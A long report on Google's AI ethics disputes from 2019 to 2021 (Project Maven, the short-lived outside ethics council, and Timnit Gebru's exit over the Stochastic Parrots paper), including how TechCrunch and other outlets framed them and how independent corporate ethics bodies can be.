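# TechCrunch's coverage of Google's AI ethics disputes, 2019 to 2021

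## TechCrunch and Google's AI ethics bodies before the disputes

Between March 2019 and February 2021, Google had three public disputes over the ethics of its work on artificial intelligence. It announced a council of outside advisers on AI ethics and dissolved it nine days later. Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google research group on the harms of AI, left the company in December 2020; she said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had founded the group and led it with her. TechCrunch, an American news site, was one of many outlets that covered the disputes. This report covers both how TechCrunch framed them and how independent an ethics body can be when the company it watches has set it up.

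Michael Arrington and Keith Teare founded TechCrunch in June 2005 to cover startups and the technology business. AOL bought the site in 2010 for about $25 million, and the telecoms company Verizon acquired it with AOL in 2015. Verizon's media arm owned it throughout the three disputes. The private equity firm Apollo bought it in 2021 together with AOL and Yahoo, and in March 2025 Yahoo agreed to sell it to the investment firm Regent, according to Axios' *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent* (2025).

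TechCrunch also runs Disrupt, an annual conference where founders pitch their companies to a panel of judges, so it has close ties to the industry it covers. In 2011, critics objected that Arrington was investing in companies the site wrote about, and he left during the dispute that followed. That episode has no bearing on how TechCrunch reported on Google eight years later.

### What a headline can show

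The evidence on TechCrunch's coverage is limited to headlines and bylines in news listings and what other publications wrote about the coverage. The text of TechCrunch's articles on the disputes was not available, so this account does not describe their arguments, quoted sources or tone.

Headlines are still useful evidence of framing, which is the choice of what to make prominent in a news report, including whose account to adopt and what to name as the cause. Because a headline is so short, that choice is easy to see. In December 2020, Platformer published *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. By using the word "fired", the newsletter sided with Gebru on the disputed question of whether she had resigned. It also named the cause as an email she had sent to colleagues, rather than the research paper she had been trying to publish.

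Under that headline, though, Platformer printed two emails in full, one from Gebru and one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, who wrote that she had resigned. Someone who saw only the headline wouldn't know that the article included Google's version in full. A single word can mislead in the same way. The word "another" in Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021) implies that Gebru was fired, while the article itself uses the softer "pushed out".

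So a headline is fair evidence of whose account an outlet adopted at the top of a story, but poor evidence of the article's balance, sourcing or argument. It is even weaker evidence about the reporter, because at many publications editors write the headlines and sometimes change them after publication.

### From Project Maven to the AI Principles

A staff revolt led Google to create its ethics bodies. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI under Project Maven (Fortune, 2018). Google insisted the technology was for "non-offensive uses only", a line Global News later quoted.

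Many employees were not reassured. In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, they described a surveillance system that would take wide-area images from drones, detect vehicles and other objects, track their movements and pass the results to the Defense Department, UPI (2018) reported. Their description did not include firing weapons, but the worry was that the technology could later help do so. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) pointed out in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that software that interprets video could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. By early April, more than 3,100 people had signed the letter, including dozens of senior engineers.

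The signatories wanted Google to cancel Maven and to write, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". More than 4,000 people eventually signed, and at least a dozen employees resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

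Greene did not present this as a concession. "We've always said this was an 18-month contract," she told them, and there would be no follow-on. Bloomberg's headline puts the decision "after" the protests, while *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) uses "forced", which makes the protests the cause. "Forced" is probably right, because Greene was pushing hard for government business at the time, including a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions, and Google had little commercial reason to walk away from a first military customer.

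Pichai published the AI Principles, Google's rules for its own AI work, on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven were objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the other six. Google then named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

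- technology likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where Google believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

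Google said it would continue working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and that it would look for more such work.

This promise was narrower than what the staff letter had asked for, which was a ban on warfare technology that would also cover contractors. Google ruled out weapons and defined the rest of that category by principal purpose. It is hard to say whether the rule would have barred Maven, since the software's immediate job was to read images and Google had maintained all along that the use was non-offensive. The next day, The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018) complained that Pichai had left himself far too much "wiggle room".

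Google wrote "we will assess" and "we will not design or deploy" but didn't say who would do the assessing or how an employee could challenge the result. Staff had asked for enforcement, but the published text set up no process for it. Google also remained free to rewrite the rules, and in February 2025, Nolan reported, it removed the explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance.

### The review groups and the Ethical AI team

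In December 2018, Google announced a formal three-group structure for reviewing new projects, products and deals. A "responsible innovation team" handled daily operations and made the first assessments. Its members included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, privacy advisers and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied technical and other specialist knowledge. A council of senior executives took on the hardest cases, including any decision that affected several products.

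For each case, the reviewers considered a best and a worst outcome and asked how large, severe and likely each would be. Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Most projects fitted the principles, but the company modified some, such as its research on visual speech recognition (software that reads lips), where it explained the benefits for people with disabilities and the limits of the model. In a few cases it held a product back. The main example was a general-purpose facial recognition service that outside developers could have built into their own software.

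That last decision is the best evidence that the reviews had real power, since Google gave up a product it could have sold. But the evidence comes from Google, which said it was waiting until it had worked through the open questions. Outsiders had few ways to check. 9to5Google noted that the company did not publicly name the leaders or members of the three groups.

By 2019 at the latest, Google's reviewers were deciding whether research was safe to publish, as well as judging products. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes an academic paper by the company's own staff on text-to-speech, the conversion of writing into a spoken voice. The researchers had found a way to train a system once on a large amount of speech and then adapt it to new settings with much less. The method could help people who had lost their voices to illness, but it could also help someone imitate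 a particular person's voice to commit fraud or get past a voice-activated lock. The reviewers considered whether publication itself might do harm. According to the update, they decided that the risk was small because the method needed better training data than stray internet recordings would provide, and because listeners could still tell the copy from the original. Google allowed the paper to be published but withheld the code for building such models from arbitrary recordings.

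The Ethical AI team, by contrast, was a research group whose job was to study the harms of AI and publish its findings. Mitchell built the team and brought Gebru into it, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist*. Google was happy to show the team off. When the article's author told the company's public relations staff in 2018 that he was writing a book about AI, they arranged a long talk with Mitchell. Mitchell and Gebru also co-wrote a paper on "model cards", short standard reports on how an AI model performs for different groups of people and what ethical concerns it raises. Google listed the paper among its fairness tools in the 2019 update.

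Gebru was already known for a 2018 study of facial recognition software, which misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time and made almost no mistakes on white men. On 7 September 2018, two years before she left Google, she spoke at TechCrunch's Disrupt conference in San Francisco. According to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Disrupt San Francisco TechCrunch 2018*, TechCrunch reporter Megan Rose Dickey moderated a separate panel on algorithmic bias the same day and also covered it for the site. Two of the group's researchers sat on the panel.

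Other publications later used photographs from the appearance. Platformer put one of Gebru at Disrupt above the two emails in December 2020. Gizmodo ran another with *Google Tries to Course Correct on Responsible AI*, a later story about a Google event at which she was not a speaker. The portrait in Fortune's *Timnit Gebru* (2021) is credited to the same photographer and to "Getty Images for TechCrunch", which suggests the same occasion. Editors were using a photo agency's good pictures of her, so their choices are not evidence about TechCrunch's reporting.

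### Five questions about independence

Critics of corporate ethics bodies often accuse companies of ethics washing, which means using such bodies to look responsible without accepting any limits. One way to test this charge is to ask how independent a body is of the company, based on who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, who pays, who controls what they publish, and whether their advice binds the company. These criteria are a working list, not an established standard, but they distinguish the three kinds of body that Google tried.

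| | Internal review group | In-house research team | Outside council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The company | The company | The company |
| Who can dismiss? | The company | The company | The company, by ending the council |
| Who pays? | The company | The company | Members usually have other jobs; Google's volunteered their time |
| Who controls publication? | The company | The company, by reviewing papers | Members can speak for themselves, unless they have agreed to secrecy |
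| Does the advice bind? | Yes, on single projects | No | No |

The internal review group had the most power but hardly any independence. Google wrote in 2019 that its senior experts had the authority to make decisions on product launches, so a product team could not simply ignore them. But the experts were employees, executives handled the hardest cases, and Google could undo the limits it had set on itself.

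An in-house research team is arguably in the weakest position of the three. It cannot stop a product, so its influence depends on what it publishes, and Google reviews research papers before its staff may publish them. In the email that Platformer printed, Dean wrote that this review applied to every paper going to an outside venue and that the company asked for two weeks to do it. There are ordinary reasons for such a review, and Dean added that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors. But it becomes a problem when a paper is about the company's own business. Gebru's disputed paper was about the risks of large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. MIT Technology Review (2020) described these as a line of research core to Google's business and reported that her exit set off a debate about what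 meaningful AI ethics research requires.

Outsiders depend less on the company for money and can speak more freely than insiders. A professor on a company's council does not lose a salary when the council closes, and is free to criticize the company. But outsiders have little control over whether the council survives or whether the company uses their advice. Walker (2019) announced Google's council on the company's behalf in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, and Google ended it in an editor's note at the top of the same page. Google had not established whether the council's advice would have any influence. In the progress update, it admitted that it had not consulted enough on the council's role or on how it would take members' views into account.

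## Google's outside ethics council, March and April 2019

Kent Walker announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC, on 26 March 2019 at EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference in San Francisco. Google wanted outside views on the hardest questions that came up under its AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It named eight members:

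- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioral economist and privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- De Kai, a computer scientist in Hong Kong who works on language and music technology
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath who had worked on AI ethics since 1996
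- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of digital ethics at Oxford
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state

Walker wrote that the council's members would serve through 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. Google planned to publish a report summarizing the discussions and encouraged members to share general lessons in their other work. According to Reuters (2019), Walker said on stage that Google wanted to "see what agenda they want to set".

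Bryson (2019), a member of the council, wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that Google had already settled much of the first agenda. The council was going to spend a full day, at least a quarter of all the time Google expected from its members, "stress testing" a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. The members could have criticized the policy in detail and perhaps agreed on changes, but Google would have decided what to do with their advice, since "there was never meant to be executive control of Google by the council."

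Google told Bryson that it had looked for people who knew things the company didn't, came from a wide range of backgrounds, would speak bluntly, and could listen and change their minds. It did not explain these criteria when it announced the council. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019) reports that Floridi had not known in advance who the other members would be.

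### Nine days

People began complaining on Twitter the day Google announced the council. One widely shared tweet mocked Google for putting a drone company's chief executive and the head of the Heritage Foundation on a council for responsible AI. When asked about serving alongside James, Bryson replied, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people." She later deleted the thread, according to the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme.

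Acquisti withdrew on 30 March. He tweeted that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI but did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him. He gave no other reason and declined to comment further, so later descriptions of his withdrawal as a protest go beyond what he said.

On Monday 1 April, a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter demanding that Google remove James. Early counts of the signatures differ slightly. By midday the organizers claimed more than 900 employees, according to CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019), but MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) gave 855 employees and 143 other people at 5:30 that afternoon, Eastern time. Silicon Republic's *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google's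 AI ethics council* (2019) reported that the number of employees had passed 1,000 by 2 April. On 4 April the organizers put it at over 2,300, with more than 300 supporters outside the company. Common Dreams (2019) reported nearly 2,500 employees the next day, and James later wrote of more than 2,500. People probably kept signing after the council closed, which would explain why the later figures differ.

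On 3 April, the American news site Vox published Piper's *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, which reported that Gibbens was now the subject of a petition too. Google told Vox the next day that it was ending the council, according to Piper's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). Vox broke the news of the closure, and Agence France-Presse credited it in *Google scraps artificial intelligence 'ethics board' days after it was formed*.

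Google said in a short statement that the council could not function as the company wanted "in the current environment", so it was "going back to the drawing board" and would look for outside advice in some other way. The statement did not mention James, the petition or any mistake by Google. Google closed the whole council before it ever met, although the staff letter had asked it to remove only one member. Google lost no decision-making power by closing the council, a point The Star makes in the headline *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019).

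On 22 April, Google employee Meredith Whittaker and a colleague published another letter, alleging that the company was retaliating against them. Whittaker, who had signed the earlier letter and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University, connected her treatment with the end of the council. Google denied retaliating and told Fortune (2019) that it commonly reassigned employees as its business needs changed.

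### How news outlets framed the dispute

The record of TechCrunch's coverage of the council consists of one phrase, quoted in Biometric Update's *Google cancels AI ethics council plans following controversy*. That article explained the objections to James by quoting TechCrunch on "conduct that could be called hateful or disinformation", and applied those words to both the Heritage Foundation and James personally. TechCrunch therefore described the objection as being about conduct as well as opinions, and hedged it with "could be called". One phrase is not enough to show whether the TechCrunch article as a whole took a side.

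Other outlets' positions were easier to identify. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) credited the staff in its headline, and its writer disclosed that he had signed the letter. The Heritage Foundation's *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left, Betraying Its Own Ideals* also attributed the board's end to the staff protest, which it deplored. Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019) called the board controversial in its headline but did not mention the protesters.

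Most headlines also called the council an ethics board or ethics council. Bryson objected, writing that it was a technology council and that there was no reason for every member to know about ethics. She is right about the name, but reporters had good grounds for using the word "ethics" because Walker had introduced the council as a complement to the AI Principles, which he called "an ethical charter".

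### The objections to the members

The staff letter was about James. In the weeks before her appointment, she had tweeted that the Equality Act, a bill against discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, was "anything but equality" and would open women's bathrooms and sports teams to "biological males". She had also written that "powerful nations" were pressing for a "radical redefining of sex". On immigration, she had defended President Trump's declaration of a national emergency, writing that "dangerous criminals, drug smugglers and sex traffickers" crossed the border every day.

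In the full text, which Gizmodo Australia reproduced, the signatories argued that AI does the most harm to people who already face discrimination, citing systems that fail to recognize trans people and systems that profile immigrants. They argued that someone who opposed protections for those groups should not advise on how to protect them from AI. This argument is stronger than a general complaint about her politics because it concerns the subject on which Google wanted advice.

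Climate was a secondary issue. The Heritage Foundation opposed regulating carbon emissions, and James had praised the Trump administration for ending what she called the "war on coal". An employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that James held "anti-science positions". But the letter does not mention climate, and the subject had less to do with facial recognition or fairness.

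The objection to Gibbens was about her business. Google's biography of her (2019) describes her service as an Air Force officer, her management of engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk military drone, and her company's work in energy and defense. Google's contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon drone program, was expiring that month. For employees who had signed the Maven letter, her appointment reopened a dispute they thought they had won. Still, knowing about drones is a qualification for advising on their use, and nobody seems to have accused her of anything comparable to James's statements.

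### Was it ethics washing?

Critics who accused Google of ethics washing objected to the council itself, regardless of who sat on it. Green (2021) writes in *Technology Ethics in Action* that companies talk about ethics to disarm their critics and keep governments from regulating them. Ben Wagner, an AI researcher in Vienna, told the Associated Press much the same in April 2019 (O'Brien and Lerman, *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*). Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another AI company over its part in Maven and signed the letter against James, told the same reporters that companies that set up oversight with no authority to restrain them seemed to be "doing it for the press of it all".

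Piper's criticism in Vox was more practical. She called a seat on the council an "unpaid, toothless position" (quoted in Strategic Finance's *The "Don't Be Evil" Company*) and argued that four meetings a year were too few for anyone to understand everything Google was doing.

Bryson did not believe the council was for show. "I just don't think Google is that stupid," she told the Associated Press. She thought Google worried about liability and wanted to be able to show it had tried to build its products properly. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called such efforts "a positive step rather than a fig leaf". But he added that a company's chief executive decides which suggestions to adopt, and that it was too early to judge.

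There is some evidence that Google wanted real advice and some that the council was for show. The facial recognition policy was serious work to put before outsiders, and a company that only wanted a council for show could have picked less outspoken people. But Google had made no promises about what it would do with the advice. It may also have had a political motive. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google had chosen James and Gibbens to appease its critics on the right, and pointed out that Pichai met President Trump around the time of the announcement.

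That was speculation, but James's account gives it some support. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019), she wrote that her foundation was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices, and that the invitation had reassured her. After the closure, she asked how Google could expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". She evidently saw the seat as part of a wider relationship between Google and conservatives, which is close to what the signatories meant when they accused the company of valuing "proximity to power".

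### The case for a politically broad panel

James wrote that Google had given in to "a rage mob", and argued that a company with so much control over what Americans read should hear from people across the political spectrum. She said the council would have tested her thinking as well as Google's, and that its other members had lost the chance to question her about her views. She rejected the charge of bigotry, described herself as "a 69-year-old black woman who grew up fighting segregation", and compared the hostility of Google's employees with what she met in 1961 as one of the first black children at a white school in Richmond, Virginia.

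Bryson, a self-described liberal, also thought political diversity on the panel made sense. If the purpose was to find a policy's weak points, Google needed people it would never hire. She believed everyone would be less safe because the council had not met, including the disadvantaged communities on whose behalf people had attacked it. Her claim is hard to assess because Google could still revise the policy or show it to other outsiders, and Bryson expected the company to find another way to get advice.

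The signatories wrote that the person who took credit for appointing James had defended the choice as "diversity of thought", which they called a misuse of the language of diversity. They argued that giving her a seat on the council endorsed her opinions as worth weighing in Google's decisions. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google engineer who signed the letter, told Kowitt that employees had been asking the company to bring marginalized people into its discussions of AI and that it had done the opposite (*Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*, 2019).

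The two sides disagreed about what a seat on the council meant. A hostile critic can be useful for finding faults in a draft, whatever her other views. But if members also lend the company their standing or speak for the public, appointing someone is a statement about whose interests count. Google wanted members to fill both roles. It had a draft to test, but it also announced their names at a public conference and said it was "honored" to do so.

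Floridi called the choice of James "a grave error" and recommended that Google remove her, but he stayed on the council because he thought it wrong to resign before trying to make a difference. Bryson had expected Google to either defend its choice or correct it. When it did neither, she tweeted that "the people who called me naive were right".

In 2024 Bryson added a postscript to her article, noting that Burns had since become director of the CIA, that Trump's allies had criticized James's leadership of the Heritage Foundation, and that the foundation had written Project 2025, a plan for a conservative administration, under James's successor. Bryson seems to imply that James was a more moderate conservative than her critics had allowed, but this doesn't answer their objection to what James had written about trans people.

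### What experts wanted instead

After Google closed the council, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked about a dozen experts what the company should do next. Several wanted a body with power. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said it must have the authority to reject projects. Evan Selinger, a philosopher, wanted "robust institutional powers" and standards for holding the body itself accountable. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute asked companies to publish how they choose members and exactly what the members do.

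Ethicist Patrick Lin complained that the council had only one philosopher and asked readers to imagine a council on AI law with a single lawyer. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted Google to pay affected communities to review its products and to put part of its profits into shared funding for AI ethics research. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change products that engineers revise constantly.

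Some of the experts saw little point in another council. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University preferred to strengthen outside opponents, and Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told people to call their elected representatives about regulation. The panel was not neutral, since Buolamwini and Keyes had both signed the letter against James and none of the experts defended her appointment. But the panel's complaints about the council's powers and meetings would have applied to any eight members.

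### The council and the five questions

The council had no independence over appointments because Google chose every member. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, argue that a poor choice of first members can threaten a whole board, citing ATEAC as the example. They suggest that a separate committee with enough time and expertise should choose the first members, and that the board should choose their successors. Meta used such a committee for its Oversight Board, which rules on what Facebook and Instagram may remove.

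Dismissal is more awkward. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Google could end ATEAC without either. But such a rule would also have protected James. Staff, in their letter, and Floridi both asked Google to use its power over the membership, the same power that makes a company's council dependent on the company. A committee that vetted candidates properly beforehand would have avoided this dilemma.

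Google did not pay the council's members, who gave it very little of their time. Axon, which makes tasers, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. Schuett and colleagues think unpaid service is reasonable only for boards with light duties.

ATEAC did best on publication. Google would have published the official summary, but members also spoke for themselves, and Bryson and Floridi openly criticized the company within days.

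The council's advice would not have bound Google. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's, and only on content moderation. Members of an advisory board can still embarrass a company by resigning. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. They had worked with Axon for three years. Google closed ATEAC before showing its members the facial recognition policy, so they had no such decision to resign over.

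## Timnit Gebru's exit and how it was reported, December 2020

Google still had an in-house Ethical AI team after it closed its outside council. In late 2020 the company fell out with Gebru, the team's co-lead, over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google already used one such model, its own BERT, in its search engine.

Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), a long Wired feature, traces the paper to September 2020. Gebru and Mitchell learned that month that 40 colleagues had met to discuss the future of the technology without inviting anyone from their team. Gebru also wrote to ask Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had published anything on the ethics of these models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper together.

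### The Stochastic Parrots paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, came out in March 2021, three months after Gebru had left Google. It discusses whether language models can be too big, drawing on earlier research rather than new experiments.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the energy and money needed to train large language models. An earlier study had estimated that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The 284-tonne figure is for an unusual method that searches through many possible designs. The estimate for a single ordinary training run of BERT was far lower, roughly the energy of a flight across America. The same study estimated that a tiny gain in English-to-German translation, 0.1 points on a standard quality score, cost $150,000 in computing.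 Bender and colleagues were most concerned with whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to suffer the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

They next argued that nobody could inspect the training data properly. Developers trained models on hundreds of gigabytes of text, mostly from the web, and its size did not make it representative. OpenAI, for example, collected the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering could make the text even less representative. The builders of one large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which would also have removed pages where gay people used such words about themselves.

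Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for the problem of datasets whose contents nobody recorded while building them and which are now too large to document. They wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document. Taken literally, that would have ruled out most of the models that Google and OpenAI were then building.

Models also learn prejudice from their training text. BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts. Testing for this was unreliable because one popular tool for detecting toxic language rated sentences as more toxic if they merely mentioned marginalized groups.

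The title comes from the last argument, that people mistake fluent text for understanding. Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability and "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning because they are used to words coming from a person. This can do real harm, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew. The researchers also thought the field was wasting effort on models that passed tests of understanding by using accidental clues in the questions.

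The claim about understanding is now much disputed. It rested on the premise that a model is trained only on text and so has no access to what the words refer to. Developers have since trained models on images too and rewarded them for correct answers, and today's models solve hard problems whose solutions they could not have copied from their training data. Many researchers take this as evidence that the models represent something about the world. Others reply that solving a problem is different from meaning something by one's words, which was also part of the 2021 argument. The points about cost and undocumented data do not depend on the claim about understanding.

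The paper had seven authors, though news reports differed on the number. Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021), list six co-authors: Gebru, Mitchell, Ben Hutchinson, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, all at Google when they wrote the draft, and Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student at Washington. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives six, four of them at Google, which fits if the count leaves out Gebru. The published version has only four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a thinly disguised form of Mitchell's name. According to an acknowledgment, an employer had required some authors to remove their names.

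### From submission to exit

According to Simonite, Gebru told Google's communications department about the paper and mentioned it to Marian Croak, a Google executive, who asked for a copy. Gebru also told Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* dates the submission for internal review to 7 October and the approval to the next day. The paper then went to an academic conference on fairness and technology that Gebru had co-founded.

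In late November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

Gebru asked what was wrong with the paper. Kacholia gave a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, but told him only to read it to her, which he did on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and notes, the objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had "engineered" its own uses of the models to avoid the problems described. The list included no specific edits. The next day Gebru sent a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. On Monday 30 November Kacholia emailed again, asking her to confirm that she would withdraw the paper or remove the names.

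Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to make sure her team was stable.

The second email, the one Platformer printed, went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google Brain, the AI lab that housed Gebru's team. Gebru began by writing that only about 14% of the organization's recruits that year were women. She told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference", since nobody held leaders accountable. Then she described the order to retract a paper and the feedback that her manager could only read aloud from "a privileged and confidential document". She suggested that colleagues focus on holding leaders accountable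 and consider outside pressure, such as from Congress.

On Wednesday 2 December Kacholia rejected the conditions. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of Gebru's message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on a road trip and first heard the news from one of her staff, who asked whether she had resigned. That night she tweeted that Dean had fired her. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* also attributes the dismissal message to Dean, but Simonite, in a later and more detailed account, writes that Kacholia sent it.

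### Dean's account and Gebru's

Dean gave his version in an email to research staff on Thursday morning. He wrote that the team had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, not the required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. Reviewers from several parts of the company then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" and told the authors why. According to Dean, the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models and the problem of bias, but ignored later research on making the models more efficient and recent work on reducing bias.

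According to Dean, Gebru replied that she would leave on a date to be arranged unless she was told everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and exactly what those people had said. Dean told staff that the company accepted this as her decision to resign. He also said he regretted that she had told hundreds of colleagues to stop work on diversity programs. This was a loose paraphrase of her advice, though she had dismissed several such efforts as pointless.

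The two sides disagree less about the timing of the review than their statements suggest. Vice's dates fit Dean's complaint about a day's notice. But they also indicate that someone at Google approved the paper, and Gebru told the Los Angeles Times that her manager had. Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind the 2018 walkouts, published data in which 41% of internal reviews came after the deadline. The group supported Gebru, but if its data are right, Google was holding her to a rule that it often ignored.

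Dean's criticism of the scholarship is weaker. MIT Technology Review read the draft and found 128 references. The draft cited several efforts to shrink models and measure their biases but described them as insufficient. Dean may still have been right that particular papers were missing, but authors normally fix that by adding citations, and Bender said she was open to suggestions. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, tweeted that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

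Gebru believed Google wanted the paper withdrawn to suppress criticism of a technology it hoped to profit from. One employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with Google teams that did similar work. Google said it kept the feedback from Gebru because managers feared she would circulate it. Simonite could not establish who made the decision, so the commercial motive is plausible but unproven.

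The dispute over whether Gebru resigned is partly about wording. VentureBeat's *AI ethics pioneer's exit from Google involved research into risks and inequality* reports her statement that she never offered to resign. The Next Web's *Backlash intensifies* reproduces a tweet from Mitchell, who had been copied on the email, saying that Gebru "didn't even mention resignation". Mitchell's team began using the word "resignated". But in her interview for the Los Angeles Times article, Gebru described telling Kacholia that she would plan to resign after a transition period unless they discussed the paper further.

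Gebru had probably offered to leave later, on certain conditions and perhaps without using the word "resign", so Dean did not invent the ultimatum. "Fired" is still the better description of what happened on 2 December, because Google made her departure immediate and gave her conduct as a reason for it.

### The open letter and Congress

Google Walkout for Real Change also published an open letter in her support. Its signatories called the dismissal "unprecedented research censorship", according to NPR (2020). They wanted Dean and the others involved to explain to the Ethical AI team how they had rejected the paper, and Google to explain itself to the public and commit to academic freedom. CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) adds that they wanted Gebru reinstated. Fortune's summary of the letter does not include that demand, though her team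 made the same demand to Pichai later that month.

More than 200 Google employees and about as many outsiders had signed by the evening of Thursday 3 December, according to NPR. *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reported more than 1,400 signatures by midmorning Pacific time on Friday, nearly 600 of them from Google. MIT Technology Review also gives the figure 1,400, but for Google staff alone, with another 1,900 supporters. By 16 December more than 2,600 employees had signed. *Stop the tech talent pipeline*, a petition written after Mitchell's firing, gives the count as 2,695 employees and 4,302 others.

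Pichai promised on 9 December to look into the circumstances of Gebru's departure. He told staff that Google had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black female leader had "left Google unhappily". Gebru responded that Pichai was sorry for how things had played out but not for what Google had done to her.

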